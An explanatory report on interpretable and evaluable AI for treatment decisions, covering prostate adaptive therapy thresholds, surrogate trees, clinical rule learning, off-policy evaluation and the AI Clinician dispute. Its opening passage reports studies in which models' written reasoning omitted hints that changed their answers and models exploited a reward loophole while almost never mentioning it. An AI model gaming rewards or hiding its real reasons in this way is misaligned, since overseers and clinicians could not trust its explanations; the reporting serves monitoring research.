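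Another method is to plant a cue in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that superficial features of a prompt could sway a model's answer while its written reasoning gave other grounds for it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested models with more extensive reasoning training. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

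They also trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a loophole, where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the loophole in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the tasks it appeared in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. A clinical model trained with a badly chosen reward could similarly learn a harmful shortcut that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

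Planted hints are artificial, and a model might leave them out of its explanation for harmless reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model may answer yes when asked whether X is larger than Y, and yes again when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be a rationalisation. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

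The results vary with the model and the test. *Lie to Me* describes one comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but that comparison used only one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. Another comparison suggested that a model's internal drafts may be more faithful than the reply a user sees. A hospital system that shows only the polished reply could therefore leave out the more informative text.

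METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has argued that a model's written reasoning can be highly informative even when it fails these tests. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning to solve a difficult problem. This is a fair objection to treating the 25 per cent figure as a general measure of honesty. Working out a long treatment plan may be more like solving a difficult problem, while a small cue in a patient's record, such as a previous doctor's preference, is closer to a hint.

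Researchers now also measure *monitorability*, how well a person can use a model's reasoning to detect what matters about its behaviour. *Lie to Me* explains that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors.

These experiments mostly used general knowledge and reasoning questions, so the rates they found may not apply to oncology. A hospital could run a similar test on its own system with fictional patients. It would ask for a treatment recommendation, then ask again after adding a line to the record saying that a senior consultant prefers a particular drug. It would then count how often the written reasoning mentioned the consultant in cases where the recommendation switched to that drug.

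## Can the network be replaced by a rule that a clinician can read?

Even with a post-hoc explanation, a black box still makes the recommendation. Developers can instead look for a short rule that can replace the network and give oncologists that rule. A study of pauses in prostate cancer treatment did this and found that a network with five hidden layers did little more than compare the tumour's size with a single number.

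### Why pausing a drug can slow resistance

Oncologists have traditionally given cancer drugs at the highest dose a patient can tolerate. In metastatic cancer this often fails because some cells may resist the drug before treatment starts. The drug kills the sensitive cells, which leaves the resistant ones with more room and nutrients. In *adaptive therapy*, the oncologist stops the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive, so that these cells keep competing with the resistant ones. The goal is to control the tumour for as long as possible rather than eliminate it.

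*Mathematical Model-Driven Deep Learning Enables Personalized Adaptive Therapy* (Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot trial of this idea in men with advanced prostate cancer. Doctors gave the drug abiraterone under the AT50 rule, pausing it when the tumour shrank to half its original size and resuming it when the tumour grew back to that original size. They tracked the tumour partly through prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. The men's cancers took a median of 19.2 months longer to progress than those of similar past patients on continuous treatment, and the men received 46 per cent less drug. However, only 4 of the 17 men had long-term control, and a comparison with past patients is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

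AT50 uses the same cut-offs for every patient. Gallagher and colleagues wanted to know whether a deep reinforcement learning system could find better times to pause treatment, and whether a doctor could understand its choices.

### The simulated patient

They trained the network on a mathematical model of a tumour with *S* sensitive cells and *R* resistant cells. The two populations grow each day at these rates:

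- Sensitive cells: r₁S(1 − N/K)(1 − 1.5D) − mS
- Resistant cells: r₂R(1 − N/K) − mR

Here N is the total number of cells, K is the largest number the body can support, m is the natural death rate, and r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates. D is 1 when the patient takes the drug and 0 during a pause. On the drug, (1 − 1.5D) equals −0.5, so the number of sensitive cells falls. The drug has no direct effect on the resistant cells.

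The factor (1 − N/K) represents competition by slowing the growth of both populations as the tumour fills the available space. The first simulated patient had a tumour at 75 per cent of K, no natural cell death and a growth rate of 0.027 per day for both types of cell. At that size, the resistant cells grow by 0.027 × 0.25, or about 0.7 per cent a day, and would take 103 days to double. If treatment halves the tumour, they grow by about 1.7 per cent a day and would double in 41 days. The benefit of keeping sensitive cells alive is therefore an assumption of the model, and the network could only learn how best to use it.

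The network received the tumour's current size, and an input layer with a small memory could carry over information from earlier visits. It did not receive the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, which a clinic has no practical way to count. At each decision it gave a probability of treating until the next one. The reward had four parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A time step without progression | 0.10 |
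| Extra for a time step without the drug | 0.05 |
| Progression (tumour 20% above its original size) | −0.10 |
| Reaching 30 years without progression | 5 |

The reward is 0.15 for each step off the drug and 0.10 for each step on it. Without discounting, 200 steps off the drug give the same total reward as 300 steps on it. Some patients might accept that exchange and others might not.

With daily decisions, the network delayed progression for an average of 745 days, compared with 662 under AT50 and 450 under continuous treatment. But it chose each action at random according to its probabilities, so identical patients received different schedules. In the supplement, Gallagher and colleagues report that the shortest course lasted about a third as long as the longest, and that a patient could well have done worse than under AT50. Less frequent decisions during training gave longer and steadier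 control, possibly because each decision then had a clearer effect. Several figures in early copies of the paper have the labels for sensitive and resistant cells swapped, an error addressed in Gallagher and colleagues' *Correction* (2025).

### Reading a threshold off the network

Gallagher and colleagues plotted the probability of treatment against the tumour's size at each decision to see what the network had learned. The points formed an S-shaped curve. The network almost always treated when the tumour was above about 83 per cent of its original size, and favoured a pause when it was below that.

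They then replaced the network with a simple switch that gave the drug above a threshold and withheld it below. Moving the threshold in either direction from the network's own value led to earlier progression. The tumour could grow past the limit before the next visit if the threshold was too high, while the drug killed sensitive cells that were holding back the resistant ones if it was too low. The best threshold was higher when the patient was seen more often.

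This is better evidence than a feature score or a heat map, because the researchers ran the rule itself on simulated patients and measured the outcomes. The case was also unusually easy, because the policy had only one measured variable and two actions, so all of it could be shown on a graph. That would not be possible with the 13 variables in ARCliDS.

### Five steps to a personal threshold

Gallagher and colleagues next fitted their equations to men from an earlier trial of intermittent hormone treatment. Twelve men in the group they considered had progressed during that trial, but the researchers left out five for whom the fitted model predicted no progression within 5,000 days. They attribute this partly to the trial's different definition of progression and partly to the model's poor fit to some patients. Five of twelve is a high failure rate for a model that has to represent the patient,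 and a clinic might not know in advance which patients' progression it would fail to predict.

A network trained only on one man, Patient 25, did badly on some of the others. Training on all seven made it safer, but it then used a lower threshold, which gave Patient 25 less time. The researchers therefore propose a separate threshold for each patient:

1. Give one cycle of AT50 and record how the tumour responds.
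2. Fit the equations to that cycle to make a virtual copy of the patient.
3. Retrain a general network on the copy, which takes about 20 minutes on a laptop.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to the network's choices and read off the threshold.
5. Treat the patient when the tumour is above the threshold and pause when it is below.

The thresholds ranged from 73 to 100 per cent of the tumour's original size. In simulation, they worked about as well as the networks they came from. For each man, the simulated time to progression was at least as long as the trial had recorded, with about half the drug that continuous treatment would have required. The comparison with the trial favours the thresholds because it compares simulated treatment with real treatment.

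The second step may be the weakest. One cycle shows how the sensitive cells respond but contains little information about the resistant ones, so Gallagher and colleagues fill in average values from earlier patients. They argue that this does little harm because the best strategy depends mainly on cell turnover, the ratio of natural death to growth, which can be estimated from the first cycle. For two of the seven men, however, the fitted model did not match what happened later.

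An oncologist can follow the finished rule without knowing anything about neural networks. The reason this patient's threshold is 73 per cent remains hidden, although a doctor could test it by running the virtual copy with other thresholds.

### Does a direct analysis support the threshold?

In *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the best threshold without a network. Using the same equations and the same seven patients, and assuming a visit every 30 days, they simulated every threshold from 20 to 120 per cent in steps of one percentage point. They also tried giving the drug for only part of the 30 days. The table shows days to progression.

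| Patient | Continuous treatment | AT50 | Best threshold, 30 days of drug | Best threshold, best number of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 924 | 976 | 980 | 980 |
| 20 | 1,501 | 1,861 | 1,922 | 2,012 |
| 25 | 1,076 | 1,844 | 2,565 | 2,967 |
| 78 | 1,252 | 1,454 | 1,468 | 1,491 |
| 85 | 682 | 751 | 758 | 777 |
| 99 | 1,293 | 1,498 | 1,512 | 1,541 |
| 101 | 1,302 | 1,487 | 1,489 | 1,505 |

Ma and colleagues then trained their own reinforcement learning network. When it could choose only between no drug and a fixed number of days of drug, it learned a single threshold close to the one from the direct search. For Patient 25, with 19 days of drug, it achieved a median of 2,934 days, against 2,967 for the best rule. The analysis therefore supports the learned rule in the sense that the network had found nearly the best threshold available. It does not show that real tumours behave this way,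 because both methods relied on the same equations and any error in them would affect both results.

Most of the benefit in the table comes from one man. With 30 days of drug, a personal threshold gains 721 days over AT50 for Patient 25 and between 2 and 61 days for the other six. Gallagher and colleagues illustrate their five steps with Patient 25, who gains 2.3 years over AT50 in their simulation. Most patients in this small group would have done nearly as well on AT50, which needs neither a network nor a virtual copy.

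Setting the threshold too high can be dangerous. For Patient 25, the time to progression rose with the threshold up to the best value and then fell sharply, because treatment came too late to control the sensitive cells. Gallagher and colleagues give Patient 12 a threshold of 73 per cent, whereas Ma and colleagues give 64 per cent. The difference may arise because the five-step method estimates the tumour from a single cycle. If Patient 12's curve has the same shape as Patient 25's, setting the threshold nine points too high would be much worse than setting it nine points too low.

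Late appointments make this problem worse. Random delays averaging five days cut the time to progression by more than a fifth under a network trained on Patient 25. Ma and colleagues found that a lower threshold preserved most of the benefit if delays averaged less than a week. An oncologist who knows that a patient often misses visits can lower a written threshold, but has no comparable way to adjust a network.

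The network learned a single threshold partly because of the choices it was given. When Ma and colleagues let their network pick any number of days from 0 to 30, it learned a graded policy for Patient 25. It gave about 3 days of drug when the tumour was below its original size, 7 days at around 105 per cent of that size, 16 days above 110 per cent and 23 days close to progression. Across the seven patients, this wider choice improved on the median result of the best single-threshold rule by up to 180 days. A doctor could still read such a policy as a table with four rows.

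If a direct search finds the best threshold, a hospital doesn't need deep reinforcement learning for this problem. Simple cut-offs similarly rivalled it for single decisions about skin lesions. Gallagher and colleagues expect deep reinforcement learning to be more useful with several drugs or dose levels, where direct calculation becomes difficult. But a policy for several drugs is also less likely to reduce to a single threshold.

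### Copying a network with a decision tree

When a policy depends on many variables, developers can fit a *surrogate policy*, usually a small decision tree that imitates the network. The S-shaped curve was a surrogate with one variable. A tree takes more work:

1. **Collect states.** The developers take patient states from records or from simulated courses of treatment. They need unusual patients as well as typical ones.
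2. **Query the network.** They run the network on every state and record the action it recommends.
3. **Fit the tree.** A program tries each variable and each cut-off and picks the split that best separates the network's actions. It then splits each resulting group again, up to a limit on the tree's size.
4. **Measure agreement.** They compare the tree with the network on states that the program did not use for fitting.
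5. **Examine the disagreements.** They look at what the remaining patients have in common and at how much the choice matters for them.

Suppose a network recommends treatment in 600 of 1,000 states and a pause in the other 400. If the program splits the states at a tumour size of 80 per cent, the group with larger tumours might contain 580 "treat" states and 20 "pause" states, and the group with smaller tumours 20 "treat" states and 380 "pause" states. A tree with that single split already agrees with the network in 96 per cent of the states.

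High agreement can hide a serious failure. In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have severe kidney disease. The network recommends a reduced dose for all 50 and the full dose for everyone else, while the tree recommends the full dose for everyone.

| Group | Patients | Same recommendation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe kidney disease | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Severe kidney disease | 50 | 0 | 0% |
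| All patients | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A developer could truthfully report 95 per cent agreement for a tree that disagrees with the network on every patient with severe kidney disease. In this example, a tree with no splits would get the same score. Limiting the tree's size makes such errors more likely, because the program gains little from using a split on 50 patients when another split would correct more mistakes.

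Either the network or the tree could be right when they disagree. The network may have learned that the drug builds up in patients whose kidneys can't clear it. It may also have seen too few such patients and learned a false pattern, which the tree has removed. An oncologist would need to look at these 50 cases, so the developers should report agreement separately for each clinically important group. They should also report the gap in Q-values between the two recommended actions. If the estimates are sound, a disagreement over actions scored 0.63 and 0.62 matters less than one over actions scored 0.63 and 0.20.

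Small disagreements also add up over a course of treatment. If a tree agrees with the network at 95 per cent of monthly visits, and the disagreements are independent, 54 per cent of patients would receive the same recommendation from both at all twelve visits in a year. After the first disagreement, a patient may enter states in which the developers never compared the tree with the network.

How much this matters depends on how the hospital uses the tree. If the network still makes the recommendation, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it misleads the doctor whenever it disagrees with the network. If the tree makes the recommendation, its faithfulness to the network no longer matters, and the hospital should ask how well patients do under the tree. Gallagher and colleagues similarly evaluated their thresholds by simulating treatment under them.

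### Rules that describe what doctors do

Developers can also skip the network and build a readable policy from the start. Such a policy may describe what doctors usually do or recommend what they should do, and the wording can be identical in both cases. For example, "Change the drug if the marker rises at two visits in a row" could summarise doctors' habits or come from comparing patients' outcomes. A clinician needs to know which kind of policy it is before following it.

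*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method for learning decision trees that describe doctors' behaviour. One dataset covered about 1,600 people in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. At each visit, the model used a dementia score and the result of the previous scan to predict whether the doctor would order an MRI scan. Another dataset covered 4,222 intensive-care patients, and the model predicted antibiotic prescriptions from eight measurements, including temperature and white blood cell count.

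An ordinary decision tree treats each visit as if it were the first. POETREE passes a summary of the patient's history from one visit to the next and uses it to adjust the tree. The tree may favour another scan for a patient with mild symptoms, but it favours stopping scans once the patient clearly has dementia. This agrees with published guidance that further tests are unnecessary after diagnosis.

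*Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük et al., 2021) used the same Alzheimer's study to describe doctors' beliefs. Its method, INTERPOLE, represents a doctor's belief about a patient as the probabilities of normal function, mild impairment and dementia. A doctor might start at 60, 30 and 10 per cent and move to 20, 55 and 25 after a poor test result. INTERPOLE plots each belief as a point in a triangle, which it divides into a region where doctors tend to order a scan and one where they don't.

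INTERPOLE allows for a doctor's mistaken beliefs. In one simulation, the doctor thought a test missed fewer cases than it did, and declared patients healthy only when about 90 per cent confident. INTERPOLE recovered that threshold, while a rival method that assumed the doctor understood the test accurately estimated it at about 70 per cent.

Pace and colleagues compared the methods with an ordinary tree and a black-box network. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each. The last two columns use the ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5.

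| Model | Clinicians' rating (out of 10) | Predicting MRI scans | Predicting antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision tree | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Black-box network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

POETREE predicted as well as the black box, so readability did not worsen predictions in this comparison. But none of the models predicted MRI orders well. Doctors may have ordered scans for reasons that the two inputs did not capture, or may have differed from one another. The clinicians gave their highest rating to the ordinary tree, which predicted barely better than guessing, so a high rating shows only that people could follow a model.

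The printed POETREE tree also simplifies the full model. Each split in the full model weighs several variables together, but the printed tree keeps only the most important one. When Pace and colleagues tested both on the MRI data, the printed tree scored 0.59 and the full model scored 0.62.

INTERPOLE's score of 0.44 comes from Pace and colleagues' comparison. Hüyük and colleagues, who developed INTERPOLE, reported 0.60 on a slightly larger set of patients from the same study. At either score, INTERPOLE leaves much of the doctors' behaviour unexplained.

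In their comments, the clinicians said POETREE's flow chart was the closest to how they worked, since they also rule out possibilities one at a time, but they found its summary of the patient's history hard to interpret. They thought INTERPOLE's triangle could mislead because it does not show the usual progression from normal function through mild impairment to dementia. Clinicians responded more favourably to INTERPOLE in Hüyük and colleagues' own survey, which included nine clinicians from four countries. All nine preferred the changing beliefs to a plain list of tests and results, and seven preferred the triangle to a reward function. Both surveys were small, and neither tested whether the clinicians made better decisions.

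Descriptive models can help a hospital review its own practice. In 8.4 per cent of visits, the doctor did not order a scan although POETREE predicted one with at least 90 per cent confidence. Hüyük and colleagues estimate that 6.5 per cent of patients had a late diagnosis and that 19 per cent of scans may have been unnecessary. These findings are reasons to look at a patient's file again, but they do not prove error, because the models do not measure whether an extra scan improved anyone's health. If most doctors share a bad habit, a descriptive model will treat it as normal and flag the doctors who avoid it.

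### Rules that recommend a treatment

A rule that recommends treatment has to be learned from outcomes. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, developed a method that produces rules of the form "OR of ANDs". In one of their illustrations, a patient should receive a drug if any of these descriptions fits:

- aged 60 or under, weighing 80 kg or less, with mild symptoms
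- aged 40 or under, weighing 80 kg or less, with severe symptoms
- aged 30 or under, weighing 100 kg or less, with severe symptoms

Each line of the rule sets a range for some of the variables. Under this rule, a 45-year-old who weighs 70 kg would receive the drug for mild symptoms but not for severe ones. A doctor can see this at once and ask whether it makes medical sense. With the variables as axes, the ranges in each line form a box, or a hyperbox if there are more than three variables.

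Developers set a maximum number of boxes, and the program searches within that limit for the set with the best estimated outcome. Tschernutter and colleagues prove that, with enough boxes and data, such rules can approximate any policy as closely as one likes. But a policy with 200 boxes would be no easier to read than a network, so it is more useful to know how well a policy with three or four boxes performs.

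In simulations, the method came closer to the best possible policy than other readable methods did, and performed about as well as black boxes. This fits Rudin's view that readable models need not be less accurate. Tschernutter and colleagues also used the method to choose between two treatments in data from ACTG 175, an HIV drug trial, and the clinical experts who saw the resulting policies rated them as highly interpretable. However, the method makes a single choice between two treatments and does not plan a sequence of them. When it learns from ordinary hospital records, it also assumes that they contain every factor that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Even a three-line rule can be wrong if doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who would have recovered anyway, and estimating a policy's benefit from such records is a separate problem.

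Developers can reduce the risk by first finding out which treatments doctors commonly give to similar patients, then letting the system choose only among those, much as Liu and colleagues did for transplant patients.

Limiting the system to treatments with enough examples in the records can also make its policy shorter. Suppose the records contain 200 episodes of low blood pressure in similar intensive care patients. Doctors gave fluids in 110, a blood-pressure drug in 84, and high doses of both in 6. If the developers require at least 10 examples of a treatment, the system can recommend fluids or the drug but not the combination, even if all six of those patients recovered. In another group, doctors may have given fluids in 195 of 200 episodes, which leaves fluids as the only option. Clinicians then need to review the policy only for groups in which practice varies.

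The limit keeps recommendations close to treatments with a record of results, but it also excludes treatments that doctors have rarely tried. If every man in a hospital's records had taken abiraterone continuously until his cancer progressed, a system with this limit could never recommend pausing it.

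## How can a recommendation be judged when the right treatment is unknown?

Suppose an algorithm recommends 3 Gy per fraction for a lung cancer patient, the oncologist gives 2 Gy, and the tumour grows back a year later. Nobody can tell whether 3 Gy would have controlled it. The tumour might have grown back at either dose, and the higher dose might also have damaged the patient's lungs. Hospital records contain only the outcome of the treatment a patient received, never the outcomes of the alternatives, which statisticians call counterfactual outcomes.

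A treatment recommendation is harder to check than a diagnosis. A pathologist can confirm under a microscope that a skin lesion was a melanoma, but no test can establish that 2 Gy was the wrong dose. Developers therefore judge the algorithm indirectly, by comparing its choices with doctors' choices, trying it on simulated patients, or searching old records for patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations. A randomised trial gives better evidence, but it compares groups, so it can't show what another dose would have done for a particular patient.

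### Agreement with doctors

*Concordance*, the share of cases in which the algorithm and the clinicians choose the same option, is easy to calculate, but it treats the clinicians' choice as correct. An algorithm that copied every past decision would score 100 per cent without improving on any of them, and each correction of a common mistake would lower the score.

Researchers can ask experts to rate the possible treatments. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a grid of treatment options, each with an expert quality score, and counted the highest-scoring option as optimal. A nearly optimal choice then scores better than a dangerous one, whereas simple concordance counts both as disagreement. But the scores are still opinions, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis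 patient as largely unknowable. Experts who can't know that effect may share the same mistaken habit. A panel is therefore poor at recognising advice that is better than its own, although it is good at catching reckless advice.

### The ARCliDS scoring scheme

Niraula and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the best radiation dose. To test ARCliDS, their radiotherapy system for lung and liver cancer, they compared each recommended dose with the dose the patient had received, and used the patient's outcome to label the recommendation. To assign these labels, they assumed that more radiation always raises both the chance of tumour control and the chance of a complication.

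| Patient's outcome | "Good" recommendation | Any other recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour controlled, no complication | Close to the doctor's dose | "Not sure" |
| Tumour not controlled, no complication | Higher than the doctor's dose | "Bad" |
| Tumour not controlled, complication | Lower than the doctor's dose | "Bad" |
| Tumour controlled, complication | Lower than the doctor's dose | "Bad" |

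"Close" means within 10 per cent of the maximum dose in the model. Only the first row counts as a good outcome. The final version of ARCliDS scored as follows.

| | Lung | Liver |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes with a "good" recommendation | 36% | 50% |
| Bad outcomes with a "good" recommendation | 74% | 30% |
| Bad outcomes with a "bad" recommendation | 26% | 70% |

Niraula and colleagues describe the first row as good clinical decisions that the system reproduced and the second as bad decisions that it improved. "Improved" is too strong, because no patient received the recommended dose. They also report that ARCliDS was "not sure" for 82 per cent of lung patients with good outcomes, which cannot be right, because adding the 36 per cent gives 118. The figures for two versions of the system were probably swapped, since 64 per cent would bring the total to 100.

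The third row of the scheme is the hardest to defend. If a patient's tumour kept growing and there was also a complication, a lower dose counts as good, even though the scheme itself assumes that a lower dose would have made tumour control even less likely. Such a patient may have needed a different treatment, but the scheme has no label for that. It also ignores how much the dose changes. If the tumour grew back after 2 Gy per fraction without a complication, recommendations of 2.1 Gy and 4 Gy count as equally good, although 4 Gy might have caused serious lung damage.

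The 36 per cent for lung patients may be only slightly better than chance. If the maximum dose is 4 Gy, a recommendation counts as close when it is within 0.4 Gy of the doctor's dose. ARCliDS chooses between 1.5 and 4 Gy, so a dose picked at random from that range would be close up to 32 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for liver patients is about 21 per cent, which makes their 50 per cent more convincing. Ideally, the recommendations would be closer to the doctors' doses when the outcome had been good, but among lung patients they were slightly closer on average when it had been bad (a typical gap of 0.55 Gy, compared with 0.66 Gy for good outcomes).

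Niraula and colleagues count only one uncontrolled tumour and seven patients with toxicity in the liver group, so the 30 per cent represents two or three people. A rule that gave every liver patient the lowest possible dose, 1 Gy, would be rated "good" for every patient with toxicity who had received more. Such a rule would be useless, but it could easily score higher than ARCliDS on the bad outcomes.

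Niraula and colleagues also trained the final outcome models on the same patients they used for scoring, so the test was not independent. They report that ARCliDS improved after they forced its dose-response curves to rise. The share of "good" recommendations for bad outcomes went from 59 to 74 per cent in lung cancer and from 10 to 30 per cent in liver cancer. But the scoring scheme also assumes that the curves rise, so the corrected system would probably score better whether or not its doses were better for patients.

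### Simulated patients

A simulation can supply the missing outcome, because a program can run it with 2 Gy and then restart it with 3 Gy for the same virtual patient. The result is only as accurate as the simulation's equations, and those in the prostate cancer study by Gallagher and colleagues did not fit every patient. Eckardt and colleagues noted in 2021 that no study had compared a reinforcement learning system's performance on simulated and real data. Such a comparison would show how far simulated results can be trusted.

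A simulation can also reproduce past results very accurately and still be wrong about a new policy. If doctors have always given the drug to patients with large tumours, researchers can use the records to check the simulation's predictions for those patients on the drug, but not its predictions for a pause in treatment.

### Finding patients who happened to follow the policy

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how a different policy would perform. Its basic form, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors made the choices the new policy would have made, so that these patients represent the rest.

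Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the formula for a patient's weight. At each decision, divide the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that the doctors would choose it:

π_new(a|s) / π_doctors(a|s)

The results for all the decisions are then multiplied together. A policy that always recommends one treatment gives that treatment a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0.

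Suppose clinicians chose the new policy's action half the time at each of ten steps. Each match multiplies a patient's weight by 1/0.5, or 2, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. The chance that a patient's treatment matched the policy at all ten steps is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and such a patient has a weight of 1,024.

In a hospital with 5,000 such patients, about five would match on average. The basic estimate of survival adds up the weights of the matching patients who survived and divides by 5,000. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the total weight of all matching patients instead. The table shows results that could occur by chance.

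| Matching patients | Survivors among them | Basic estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 82% | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 102% | 100% |
| 7 | 6 | 123% | 86% |

The basic estimate would be correct on average over many hospitals, but it could give a single hospital a survival rate above 100 per cent. The weighted estimate always stays between 0 and 100 per cent, which makes it look more trustworthy than it is. It still depends on only three to seven of the roughly 5,000 people.

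Real data give similar results. Gottesman and colleagues used the records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, with up to 20 decisions per patient. Survival scored +100 and death −100, with later outcomes discounted. The unweighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the range of possible scores. One weighted method that also used a model of how patients respond suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors', but this possible advantage disappeared without the model.

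A third approach used the model alone and gave steadier estimates, but they were impossibly high. The doctors' policy was worth about 30 points, and a policy under which nobody died would have been worth about 50. The model estimated about 70 for the learned policy, a value that would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time.

One useful figure is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of patients the estimate depends on. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) report that a test group of 3,855 sepsis patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. The number is larger when the new policy stays close to existing practice. They conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining what doctors already do. Old records therefore give the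 least support to the promise of discovering a new way to treat cancer.

Clinicians can at least check the few observations that most affect the estimate. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding the observations whose removal would change the estimate most. In the example above, a recording error in one of the five matching patients could move the estimate by 20 percentage points. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) proposes using a small set of typical cases to show where a new policy differs from current practice. This is useful because an overall value can hide a group of patients for whom the policy is dangerous.

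The way developers summarise a patient can matter as much as the statistics. In their 2018 study, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and learned a policy that assigned a treatment to each group. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first one on only about 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to about 14 per cent. Most or all of these policies must have been wrong for many patients, even though they came from the same data and method.

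### Reasons missing from the record

More patients would make these estimates more precise but would not remove confounding. An oncologist may choose a lower dose because a patient looks frail, without recording the frailty. Frailty then affects both the dose and the outcome, so an estimate based only on the record mixes the effect of frailty with the effect of the dose.

Suppose 100 fit patients and 100 frail patients have radiotherapy, and the dose makes no difference to survival. Doctors give the higher dose to 80 of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones. Two years later, 80 per cent of the fit patients and 40 per cent of the frail patients are alive.

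| | Alive after the higher dose | Alive after the lower dose |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Frail | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| All | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 |

The higher dose seems to raise survival by 24 percentage points. If the record includes frailty, importance sampling can remove this false benefit by weighting each patient by the inverse of their chance of receiving the dose they got. Fit patients on the higher dose get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and frail patients on it get 1/0.2, or 5. Estimated survival on the higher dose becomes (64 × 1.25 + 8 × 5)/200, or 60 per cent, and the same calculation for the lower dose also gives 60 per cent. If frailty is missing from the record, all 200 patients appear to have had an even chance of either dose, so everyone gets a weight of 2 and the false 24-point benefit remains.

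Adding data from ten thousand more patients would only make a false benefit look more certain. Matsson points out that no statistical test can verify that the data include every factor that influenced clinicians' decisions, so developers have to ask the clinicians what those factors were.

Confounding can also work against a treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found in 2018 that standard algorithms tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data included almost no very sick patients who went without treatment, so the algorithm rated that option above one with known poor results. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) adds that Q-values for untried treatments can be too high even if every decision in the data was the best one available.

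Developers can estimate how much a hidden factor might matter. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) did this with simulated sepsis patients. With one estimator, the estimated value of a new policy was 0.546 with no allowance for differences between the data and the real process, and 0.381 with the largest allowance tested. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure, but someone still has to judge how large an allowance is realistic.

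### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known argument about these methods concerns sepsis. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system used a table of 750 patient states and 25 dose combinations, so it was reinforcement learning without a deep network. Its difficulties came from the evaluation and would apply equally to a neural network.

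Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model from one hospital's records, chose the one with the best guaranteed performance, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other intensive care units. Its policy had an estimated value of 84.5 by weighted importance sampling, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

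Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the original paper's 500 versions, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors also scored higher than the clinicians. They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whom the system would have treated differently. The clinicians' score includes patients who died despite good care, but those deaths barely affect the system's score if its treatment would have differed from the doctors'.

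In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the score for the no-drug policy was misleading. The method can only evaluate that policy on patients who received no drugs, and these patients were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors had given.

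This is a good defence against the charge that the system had learned to leave patients untreated, but a weaker defence of the score, because a method that ranks withholding all treatment above ordinary care can also be wrong about other policies. The patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's policy are also a selected group. Komorowski and colleagues accept that little can be inferred about cases where the system and the doctors differ, which are the cases where a clinician would most want to know which treatment was right.

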